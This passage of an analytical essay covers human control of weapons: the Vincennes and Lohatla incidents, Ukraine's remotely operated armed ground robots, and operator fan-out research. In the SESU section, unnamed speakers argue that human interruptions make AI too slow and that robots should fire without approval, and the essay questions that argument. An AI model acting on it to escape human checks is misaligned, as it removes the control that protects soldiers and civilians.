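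Hawley and the Defense Science Board both wanted soldiers to make the real decisions, but by 2017 Hawley thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect soldiers to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still accepts the automatic mode, because a crew that insisted on checking every shot would be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. His conditions for using it are that crews learn from experience when the system can be wrong and train on hard cases until they are experts, and that developers test the people and the machine together early enough to change the design.

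The Army responded by revising the software. It also added a coordination centre to the battalion's command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements alone. When it tested these changes in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them recurred "all-too-frequent[ly]", and the request to release the software mostly omitted the human problems. By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's classifications, and the Army had added oversight of firing decisions. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other posts before they became proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the test script. This matters because American rules now require realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

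### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The first reports made it sound like a runaway robot. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. Within days ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was looking into a possible software glitch.

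The defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), corrected most of this. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The guns have an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries, but all eight were in manual mode that day. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots down the line in under a second.

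Other accounts of the burst give different figures. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second for the same number of shots, which cannot be right because one barrel would have had to fire at least 120 shots a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports eight shells in two seconds. On any of these figures, nobody had time to understand what was happening and stop it.

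According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a board of inquiry found a mechanical failure in the connection between the selector lever for the gun's hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police both ruled out a software fault and human negligence. On the published findings, the gun malfunctioned under manual control and did not choose its own targets.

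Some people doubted that the broken part alone explained the nine deaths. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that someone had been negligent. The available information suggested to him that the gun's end-stops were not in place. These physically prevent a gun from turning beyond a set arc and disconnect its electrical and hydraulic systems. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, an opposition politician asked about similar safety pins and demanded the full report. A later defence minister had confirmed that the report was complete but had not released it.

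Requiring human approval to fire would have made no difference at Lohatla, because the crew had already decided to fire at a proper target before the gun turned away from it. A stop button would have been too slow. End-stops, which physically limit how far a gun can turn, might well have saved the soldiers because they work even if nobody notices the fault. A machine gun on a ground robot with infantry beside it could be limited in the same way.

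The army suspended firing of all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a parliamentary reply on People's Assembly, a South African site that follows parliament. The board of inquiry recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before further training, redesigning them for safer handling, and testing them again before the army accepted them back.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with displays and missiles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the incident. In his endorsement, included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Crowe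 wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensors had collected accurate data.

The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. It headed towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. According to Snopes, a fact-checking site, the ship's crew called it on military and civilian emergency frequencies but not on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner was most likely to answer. The flight lasted seven minutes. When the captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

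The crew made two errors about the aircraft, the first of which concerned its transponder. The Airbus was sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. One operator also saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The Airbus was not sending that code. The reply may have come from another plane, because the operator had pointed the query at the area around the airfield and the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft unless someone adjusted it by hand. Snopes writes that no console showed a Mode II signal, but according to Crowe, at least one query, and possibly two, registered it.

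The second error concerned the aircraft's altitude. Captain Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then began to report that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, when it was climbing. Three others believed the same, though perhaps not independently. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The investigators could not reconcile the reports with the recorded data, and Crowe called this by far the most puzzling mistake.

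Aegis gave the crew of the Vincennes an accurate track of the aircraft, and the crew misinterpreted it. Some later accounts, including Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), say instead that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official investigation contradicts this. Crowe stated that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that people still had to judge this. The Vincennes is therefore a case of human misjudgement, to which awkward equipment contributed somewhat, but it is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis made no identification for the crew to reject.

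A human was fully in the loop, since Rogers himself decided to fire. Another approval step or a stop control would have helped only if the person using it had looked at the altitude data instead of listening to the same reports. Crowe doubted that correcting any one error would have changed the decision, because the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact closing on a ship in combat. He had reasons to be lenient. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had at first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, and Fogarty's inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Still, his argument about the time available is hard to dismiss. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute and Rogers wanted to fire before it came much nearer than ten miles, so he had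 roughly a minute left when the altitude reports went wrong at about 15 miles.

Crowe found no culpable conduct on board. He recommended that senior officers in the ship's combat information centre confirm any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire. He also recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that the captain have some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

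In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The first jet's two aviators ejected, and the second missile missed. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators called the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication and oversights after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

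## Ukraine's armed ground robots, 2024 to 2026

Operators of Ukraine's armed ground robots mostly look at camera pictures and judge for themselves what they see, whereas the Patriot crews in Iraq worked from symbols software put on a screen. But the robot operators are kilometres away, and jamming can cut off both the picture and their ability to fire.

Ukraine turned to robots partly because it was short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that frontline units were often at only 50% to 60% of full strength, and that in some sectors a dozen fighters at most held five to ten kilometres of front. The Third Army Corps, commanded by Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, includes the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot strike company, NC13. The corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem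 Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August, according to the Defence Ministry. Most of these missions delivered supplies or brought back the wounded. Assaults by robots with gun turrets numbered only in the dozens.

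*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that combat makes up 2% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade. If that share held across the army, robots would have carried out about 500 combat missions in August. The real figure is probably lower, because this brigade has a specialised strike unit and many others are only starting to use armed robots. Besides assaults, combat can include firing from a defensive position or driving explosives into a trench.

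### With infantry and in its place

NC13 has sent robots into an assault with infantry. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych (call sign Makar), described the operation in Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026). One robot carrying explosives blew up the Russian position before the assault began. A second crossed the field alongside the infantry and, on command, attacked coordinates supplied during the fight. A third covered the soldiers with an Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher as they crossed open ground. Artillery fire killed one soldier, and a fourth robot brought back the body.

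This action comes closest to a true mixed unit of all the Ukrainian actions described here. A robot's mistake is also most dangerous to soldiers in this kind of action, because a grenade launcher supporting moving infantry can hit them. Zinkevych does not say who gave the command, who supplied the coordinates or whether a soldier on the field could have stopped either robot.

Robots have been more useful in defence. Units usually dig the larger ones in on the second or third line, where they can wait for days and watch for movement. One operator in a shelter can cover three or four sectors this way, though one person may not be able to supervise that many guns properly. NC13 put a robot with a Browning heavy machine gun in a former infantry position, and it fired whenever the battalion's command asked.

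An officer with the call sign Matematyk, who leads the robot unit of Khartiia, a National Guard formation, told Ukrainska Pravda that headquarters do not always allow for armed robots' technical limits when sending them into action. He wants robot specialists to adjust the tasks. Until they do, some commanders who use these weapons will lack the knowledge that most accounts of meaningful human control require.

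### Forty-five days at the front

In 2025, a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, defended a road junction with the help of aerial drones. The drones spotted a threat, someone confirmed it, and the operator then received a signal and fired from about ten kilometres away, according to Third Army Corps officials quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The officials did not say who confirmed the threat. It may have been the drone crew, in which case the operator relied on someone else's identification of the target.

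Zinkevych said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* that the robot went to several positions during the 45 days, each time at the request of a local command and observation post. Counting the post, at least three groups of people took part in the decision to shoot, and the operator may have been the last to learn about the target.

"Held a position for 45 days" also overstates the robot's time there. It left every two days for servicing by a crew about four kilometres behind the line. Servicing took four hours at first and two after the unit bought spare batteries, so the robot was away for at least 4% to 8% of the time. It may have been away much more, because UNITED24 Media reported that the operator sent it to the front each morning for a shift. It is unclear from the published accounts what covered the junction while the robot was away.

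Even the date of the operation is uncertain. Washington Technology puts it in the summer, and Business Insider puts it in December. Reports of it had appeared by 15 November, so the December date probably comes from the video the corps released that month.

DevDroid says a radio signal controls the vehicle. Neither the corps nor Zinkevych mentions the link failing, though it would be remarkable if it never failed in six weeks. They do acknowledge that the batteries and ammunition ran short.

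Some later descriptions attribute the shooting to the software. *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, states that the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces". The entry's text is AI-generated and contradicts the military's account. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, reports that NC13's operators controlled the robot from a secure shelter.

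### The squad north of Dobropillya

In July 2026 Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment attacked five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied small buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. It used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns, all with human operators, according to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026). The regiment sent no infantry and reported that all five Russians died.

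The regiment knew about the squad before the robots set out. The commander of its drone battalion, identified only as Artem in Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*, said his unit prepared the attack after receiving intelligence on Russian positions. Commanders had therefore chosen the target in advance, and the operators had to decide where to aim, when to fire and when to stop. Small aerial drones watched the buildings and helped direct the fire.

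The ground robots opened fire first, according to razomua.media's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*. A heavy bomber drone and a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive aircraft that its pilot steers through an onboard camera, then finished the attack. One Russian tried to take cover in a neighbouring building, and a heavy drone struck him there. Someone chose him as an individual target, and everything published suggests it was a drone operator.

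The Droid can communicate through Starlink satellite internet, the mobile phone network, or a mesh network, in which radios relay the signal to one another. The reports do not specify which the regiment used. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink had made operations like this one possible. Artem said all the ground robots returned undamaged, so the attack offers no evidence of what they would have done without a link.

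The robot moves at no more than seven kilometres an hour and its gun is effective to about one kilometre. At that speed, it needs nearly nine minutes to cover the last kilometre to its target. Its operators therefore have far longer to change their minds than the captain of the Vincennes had, at least until the shooting starts. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they can also wait without fearing for their lives. The press accounts do not say whether the regiment used that time to check the houses for civilians.

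### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Reports in early November 2026 described a much larger attack, in which the Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots and no infantry against Russian positions near Lyman, also in the Donetsk region. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two robots carried Mk 19 grenade launchers, 18 carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

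All these figures come from Russian Telegram channels, which had a reason to make the attack sound large because they also reported that Russian forces had repelled it. Some footage exists, and the Israeli military commentator Igal Levin was the first to point it out, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал (*Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, 2026).

The article describes the robots as remote-controlled but does not report who found the Russian positions, who approved the attack or what kind of link the operators used. Because the robots were attacking fixed positions, commanders had presumably picked these beforehand, as they did at Dobropillya. The operators would then have had to find particular trenches and vehicles through the robots' cameras while the robots, and possibly the operators too, were under attack.

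Russian FPV drones and bombs dropped from the air stopped the advance. Axe (2026) agrees in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won. The available accounts indicate that the robots failed because the Russians hit them. It is unclear whether jamming also cut any of them off, how many were lost, or what happened to the explosive robots that never reached a trench. An immobilised vehicle full of explosives still endangers anyone who approaches it, and its operator may no longer be able to detonate or disarm it.

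### What the software does

Makers describe their robots as much more capable than anything outsiders have seen them do. Reporters from two news organisations have watched ground robots at work, and both saw people controlling them remotely. In the NC13 command centre, Reuters watched operators use handheld controllers to fire a robot's machine gun at a line of trees. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) describes a pilot driving a supply robot from 40 kilometres away.

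The units themselves report using software for some of the work between driving and firing:

| Function | What units or reporters describe | What makers claim, or what is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | An operator steers through the cameras | DevDroid says the Droid can set its own course; Business Insider calls the extent of this "still unclear" |
| Detecting | The turret sweeps a sector that the operator has set, picks out movement or heat and alerts the operator | How often it misses people or raises false alarms |
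| Tracking | The turret follows what it has detected | The Droid's software can lock on to a target and help to hit it |
| Aiming | Software corrects for distance, wind and movement; a grenade turret aims at coordinates that the operator enters | How accurate this is in combat |
| Firing | A person fires | Whether one grenade turret can fire by itself inside a marked zone |

The claim about locking on comes from a description of the Droid in *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом (відео)* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна on the Dobropillya attack. The report describes soldiers controlling the robot remotely but does not state that they used the lock-on function.

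Zinkevych says operators already find the turret's detection alerts useful, but the alerts also affect where operators look. An operator covering four sectors will spend most of the time on the one where the turret has found something, and may miss a person it has not detected. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a human controls the firing to avoid friendly fire, which is sensible because heat signatures look the same on both sides.

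The last row of the table matters most. Zinkevych told Ukrainska Pravda that a grenade turret can store 10 to 15 targets, and that an operator can mark the edges of a wood. If infantry are moving there, he said, the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". He may have meant that an operator who knows infantry are in the wood orders the turret to fire, and the software spreads the grenades across the area. Or he may have meant that the turret detects the infantry and opens fire on its own, which would make it an autonomous weapon by any of the usual definitions.

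The first meaning is more likely, because Zinkevych was explaining how the software simplifies aiming and also said that a soldier controls the turret remotely from cover. Even then, the operator has chosen an area rather than a person. Anyone in the wood is in danger, including someone who has dropped his rifle, as in an ordinary artillery barrage.

In July 2026, a Ukrainian sea drone reportedly put a ground robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. Bidochko writes that the robot had a machine gun with an AI-assisted targeting system and engaged targets. Noone reports that the raid's outcome is unclear. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from steadying the gun to picking out people, and neither account describes what the software did during the raid.

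### How jamming moves decisions on to the robot

The link to a ground robot carries pictures to the operator and commands back to the robot. Hills and vegetation interfere with the signal even without jamming, and this affects robots close to the ground more than aircraft. Starlink is more resistant to interference than ordinary radio because it switches quickly between high frequencies, although Tollast told Noone that it is "not impervious".

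Controlling armed robots through Starlink also gives a private company power over them, because the company can cut off an army's access. In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage. Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service.

Someone has to decide in advance what a robot does when it loses its link to the operator. If it stops where it is, people still decide whether to shoot, but the unit may lose the robot. If it drives home or continues to a preset point, software does the driving. If the operator has already marked a target, the software can keep the gun on it and perhaps fire. A person has still chosen that target, but can no longer call off the attack if the target surrenders or turns out to be a civilian. If the link fails before anyone has marked a target, the robot must either hold its fire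 or choose a target itself.

Engineers have reason to automate these functions in roughly that order. Ukrainska Pravda describes robots that detect when GPS is jammed and switch to other ways of finding their position. Matematyk says artificial intelligence already helps make up for unreliable signals but does not specify how. Autonomous driving would come next, but mud is one of the main obstacles for now. Noone reports that even the latest machine-vision systems struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines.

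Driving and shooting are separate acts for a robot with a gun, but when the robot is itself the bomb, reaching the target is most of the attack. In a tactic called Griffin, heavy aerial drones carry such robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines and set them down. According to 24 Канал, the robots then begin to move autonomously towards preset targets. The outlet does not report who triggers the explosion. Unless a person watches the last stretch and detonates the charge, the final human decision is the choice of a target location, perhaps hours earlier.

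An army can resist this pressure. Fibre-optic cable, which 24 Канал names as one remedy, carries a signal that jammers cannot block, though a ground vehicle can snag or cut the cable. A unit can also accept that a robot is useless until its lost link returns. That is acceptable when a robot costs $10,000 to $30,000, as Washington Technology reports, and carries no crew.

Requiring a robot to hold its fire until a human gives permission is harder to accept when the robot guards a junction alone, because the enemy can walk past while it waits. Commanders therefore stand to gain more from letting robots shoot without permission as robots replace more of the infantry. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose this because children and elderly people still live in the areas where their forces operate. Corps officials likewise said that a soldier must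 control everything that happens in war. These are statements of intent, and nobody has yet tested them under effective jamming of Starlink.

### Who has the authority now

So far, authority over lethal force has passed mainly from the infantryman to other people. An infantryman in a trench used to see the enemy, decide and fire. With a robot in the trench, a drone crew sees the enemy, a command post asks for fire and an operator shoots, and they may all be in different places. When the supply robot that Indyukhova watched set out from near Kupiansk, its driver was 40 kilometres away and its escort drone's pilot was at another post about 20 kilometres away. The officer in charge said people could run the same operations "from anywhere in the world".

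Many people take part in a robot attack even when no soldier is on the battlefield. Khartiia said that dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers and others were behind an attack near Kupiansk that killed about ten Russians by the unit's own count, according to UNITED24 Media. During Khartiia's first such assault, near Lyptsi in December 2024, the operators stayed in constant contact with one another, UNITED24 Media reports. Soldiers also did the final assessment, finding Russian bodies when they went in afterwards to secure the position, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*.

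The robots may also have moved some decisions down the hierarchy. According to Bidochko, officers of the Third Army Corps say that a shared live picture lets a junior officer coordinate units directly, without waiting for approval from the chain of command. That officer sees what the operators see and can decide faster, but superiors have fewer chances to refuse.

The soldiers nearest the robots appear to have gained the least. A rifleman advancing beside a grenade-launching robot depends on an operator he cannot see, who depends on a screen. Reuters described the NC13 video feed as black and white, which must make it harder to tell uniforms apart.

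### Surrender, lost links and friendly fire

The best-documented surrender to ground robots took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. ITC.ua reported that infantry had twice failed to take a Russian position there before the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked it with machines. Aerial drones and explosive robots struck first. According to Deccan Herald, one remote-controlled robot drove in and exploded while others stayed back and monitored the position. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines.

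NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) adds that the Russians surrendered as another robot approached their ruined dugout. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* calls the capture the first of its kind in military history. All these reports rely on the brigade's own account and video.

The two men survived because someone watching read their cardboard sign and kept the next robot from exploding. The law protects soldiers who surrender, but a robot that had lost its link and was driving to preset coordinates could not have responded to the sign.

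It is unclear how often this has happened. NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's robots, and these may be the same two men. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy later announced that uncrewed systems alone had taken a position and that its occupiers had surrendered, but he did not name the operation. 404 Media suggested he meant Khartiia's assault north of Kharkiv. The 2025 surrender fits his description better, because the soldiers in Khartiia's assault found only bodies.

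Most recorded cases of lost links involve robots that were carrying something other than a gun. In March 2026, for example, a robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk to fetch a wounded soldier. Bidochko writes that an FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. A jammed round can also leave an armed robot unable to fire until a person can reach it, although engineers have begun to fit some models with remote reloading.

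The published accounts of these actions include no case in which an armed robot hit its own side or fired after its operator lost control. This is weak evidence that such incidents have not happened, because the units choose which videos to release and use them to attract donations and recruits. The American inquiries into the Patriot had witness statements and recorded data, but nobody has published equivalent evidence on how often the Ukrainian robots' links fail, what the robots do next, or how many times operators refuse to fire or hit the wrong person.

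### Russian robots

Russia also uses ground robots regularly, including for supply and evacuation. In May 2026, Ukraine began listing destroyed Russian ground robots separately in its count of enemy losses, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*. An officer who spoke to Indyukhova thought Ukraine's robots were advancing faster than Russia's, though he was not a neutral judge. Kryzhanivska expects the two sides' ground robots to fight each other soon.

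Most of what is known about Russia's role in this fighting is about how it destroys Ukrainian robots. Kramarenko reports that in July 2026 Russia's defence ministry claimed drones had destroyed two robots armed with machine guns in the Zaporizhzhia region. Little has been published about who fires Russia's own armed ground robots, or under what orders. Since losing Starlink, Russian operators have had to rely on links that are easier to jam, so their commanders have a stronger reason than Ukrainian commanders to let software take over. It is unclear from the available reports whether they have done so with ground robots.

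## The US Army simulation in which human intervention slowed the robots

Jamming is one reason for an army to let robots shoot without permission. Some American researchers drew another, speed, from a simulation they presented in October 2020. The simulation was part of System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a programme run by DARPA and the US Army. According to DARPA's *SESU*, a summary of the finished programme, the aim was to help a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers, with little support from the rear, disrupt a much larger enemy and the weapons that keep other forces out of an area. The unit would use large numbers of cheap autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles. Martin (2020), in *DARPA Taps Northrop, Raytheon, Collins Aerospace to Develop Counter-A2/AD Platforms*, lists contracts with three companies worth $45.3 million in total.

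The fullest account of the simulation is Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020), which covers an Army conference where reporters had agreed not to name the speakers. Real soldiers commanded simulated swarms. Once the swarms had a mission, their software was supposed to organise them, recognise threats and targets, and "deal with them". But when the researchers gave the software control, a SESU expert said, "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". Sending a picture of the target and waiting for someone to look at it and press "fire" took "an eternity at machine speed". The expert concluded that "if we slow the AI to human speed…we're going to lose."

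It is less clear whether any of the simulated units lost. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reports that human intervention slowed units enough to make them lose to companies with less human involvement. But the Breaking Defense article it cites for the presentation contains only the expert's warning. The claim that units lost may come from New Scientist, which the magazine also cites, or from someone mistaking the warning for a result.

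Neither article gives the number of simulated battles, the scores, the length of the delays or the rules under which soldiers could step in. DARPA's summary gives no results. Most importantly, none of these accounts reports how often the soldiers were right to interrupt. If they were stopping attacks on the wrong targets, the delay had some value. The accounts also don't distinguish between interruptions that stopped a robot from firing and those that sent it somewhere else.

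Even a clear win would not be evidence that the robots chose lawful targets. Breaking Defense calls the simulated environment "radically simplified" and notes that AI could not yet do the same job in the real world. Programmers decide what counts as an enemy in a simulator, and a simulated soldier surrenders or a farmer crosses the field only if they have programmed it. If the score counts only enemy losses and time, stopping the robots from shooting the farmer would count only as a delay.

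The conference speakers also complained that intervention limits robots to tactics that people can think of. Software that learns by trial and error over thousands of games sometimes finds a brilliant move that no human had considered. An Army scientist described watching it discover "very tricky and interesting tactics". But people will not have checked such a new tactic against the law of armed conflict, and it may work only because of something the simulator leaves out.

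### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers who study how people work with robots had described the limit behind this result years earlier. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on how much time the person must spend on it at each interaction. Dividing the interaction time by the sum of the two times gives the share of the person's attention that one robot takes up. Fan-out is one divided by that share, which works out as:

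robots per operator = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a robot can drive alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, it takes up a fifth of the operator's time, so one person can handle five robots. If the robots meet the enemy and each can be left for only 20 seconds between 15-second firing decisions, the formula gives 20 ÷ 15 + 1, or about 2.3, so one person can handle two. If a new decision instead comes up every 20 seconds, counted from the start of the last one, each robot is alone for only five seconds, and one person can handle just one.

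An operator who controlled five robots well on the approach can therefore be unable to supervise even three of them once the shooting starts, although no equipment has failed. The formula also assumes that the robots need attention one at a time. If two of them find targets at the same time, one has to wait or the operator has to rush.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later divided interaction time into four parts: the operator checks all the robots and picks the one that needs help, recalls what it was doing, works out what it should do next, and gives the command. Giving the command takes little of this time, so a quicker "fire" button would save little. Checking the robots and switching between them takes longer as their number grows, so the 15 seconds in the example would increase too.

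Olsen and Wood also changed the formula to divide the time a robot stays active after a command by the interaction time, without adding one. For a robot that stands still until its operator makes a firing decision, this gives 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.3. The two answers are compatible because one of the 2.3 robots the operator can serve on average is always waiting for a decision, which leaves only 1.3 working at any moment.

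Olsen and Wood's experiments used simulated search robots that did not shoot, but the users behaved much like the soldiers in SESU. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a robot could run before it got stuck, and found that users left it alone for much less time. When users saw a robot heading into a dead end, they redirected it before it arrived, and they were right to, since the robot had not detected the problem. They also didn't trust robots to solve small problems, and gave them shorter tasks.

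In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. They found that the two most common earlier models overestimate how many robots people can handle. Better robots will not raise that number much if their operators keep checking on them.

Tasks that need few decisions allow much larger fleets. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of one-person control of inspection drones, estimated that a drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds. Each manual takeover after a collision warning or loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including time to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could run about seven drones. The study tested fleets of five, ten and 15, but the drones were not under attack and the pilots did not have to decide whether to kill anyone.

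### Robots in real platoons

The Army's physical robots have needed many more people than the simulated swarms. Osborn's *Army Robot Vehicles Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes an early test in which soldiers in two converted Bradley armoured vehicles controlled four robots built from old M113 carriers. The robots scouted and called for artillery or mortar fire, but used their own weapons only when people directed them to. Osborn attributes this restriction to a doctrine requiring a human in the loop, although the Pentagon's written policy does not require a human to approve each attack.

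At Fort Carson in Colorado in 2020, each robotic combat vehicle had one soldier to operate it and another to fire its gun. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports how four of these crews scored in live-fire gunnery under standards the Army wrote for crewed vehicles. A crew needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify on each engagement. Two crews averaged about 98 over seven engagements. A third scored 100 on six and zero on the other. The least experienced crew failed four of the seven because it was slow to identify targets and then took too long to fire.

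Three of the four crews mostly met the Army's ordinary time standards with a person firing every shot. The sample is small, and the crews were not under fire, but this is still better evidence of how much human control slows a robot than the SESU expert's remark, at least for one robot with its own gunner.

The Fort Carson soldiers also did many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the automated systems. On a scale from 1 to 7, the operators rated the robots an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous ability, while the gunners rated them 3.50 and 2.00. Brewer and colleagues suggest that technical faults and a speed limit in autonomous mode contributed to this. If so, the soldiers who took over the driving had good reason to, because autonomous mode was slower.

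Army units have often needed more people to control the robots they add. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that a cavalry platoon used two control vehicles for four robots in July 2024 and found that it needed a third. The platoon used three control vehicles at the National Training Center in California that September. Colonel Scott Shaw, who worked on the Army's future ground forces, told Lacdan that in some cases the Army had "two Soldiers to one robot" and was working towards one soldier controlling many robots.

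The Army's first robot platoon for the infantry had a similar ratio. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes a platoon of 18 soldiers that an experimental company at Fort Moore, Georgia, began to form in September 2023. Nine of the soldiers were in the ground section, which had three robots that usually carried machine guns. Each robot had an operator and a team leader who also served as gunner. Two more soldiers operated unarmed robot dogs, and a section leader commanded them all. This arrangement put the robots into an existing chain of command, with a person at each level. During an attack, the section leader controlled the robots' fire as the leader of a weapons squad controls machine guns, by setting the rate of fire and keeping the enemy suppressed.

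The main problems that Young and Winstead describe do not include human approval. The ground robots could not operate far from their controllers, though an aerial drone that relayed the signal extended their range. Batteries needed careful management, and the unit's radios, drones and robots could jam one another. Humans were too slow for the robots in SESU, whereas here the riflemen kept opening fire too early, before the robots could absorb the first contact with the enemy as intended.

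Army Times' *The robots are coming* reports that Army leaders at the large Project Convergence exercise in March 2024 also named conditions that had little to do with how fast a person can approve a shot: a network that works and is easy to use, protection from cyberattack, and the right amount of autonomy. A year later, soldiers and robots again fought together at Fort Irwin in California, in what the Army calls human-machine integrated formations. That exercise pointed to a need for more robots, according to Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025). Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* reports that the Army planned to field its first regular human-machine platoon in fiscal year 2027.

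In 2026 the Army tried robots in several kinds of unit, mainly to keep soldiers out of the most dangerous places. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army uses ground robots and combat vehicles* describes a ground robot that supported a live counterattack exercise in Morocco in May. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, reports that soldiers at Fort Bragg used uncrewed systems in August to help break through obstacles. The Army Reserve compared a combat engineer company with a formation that had robots, according to the U.S. Army's *From manned breach to robotic maneuver*. In November, Singsit (2026) reported in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* that the Army had combined drone strikes, ground robots and existing missile systems in a live-fire demonstration there.

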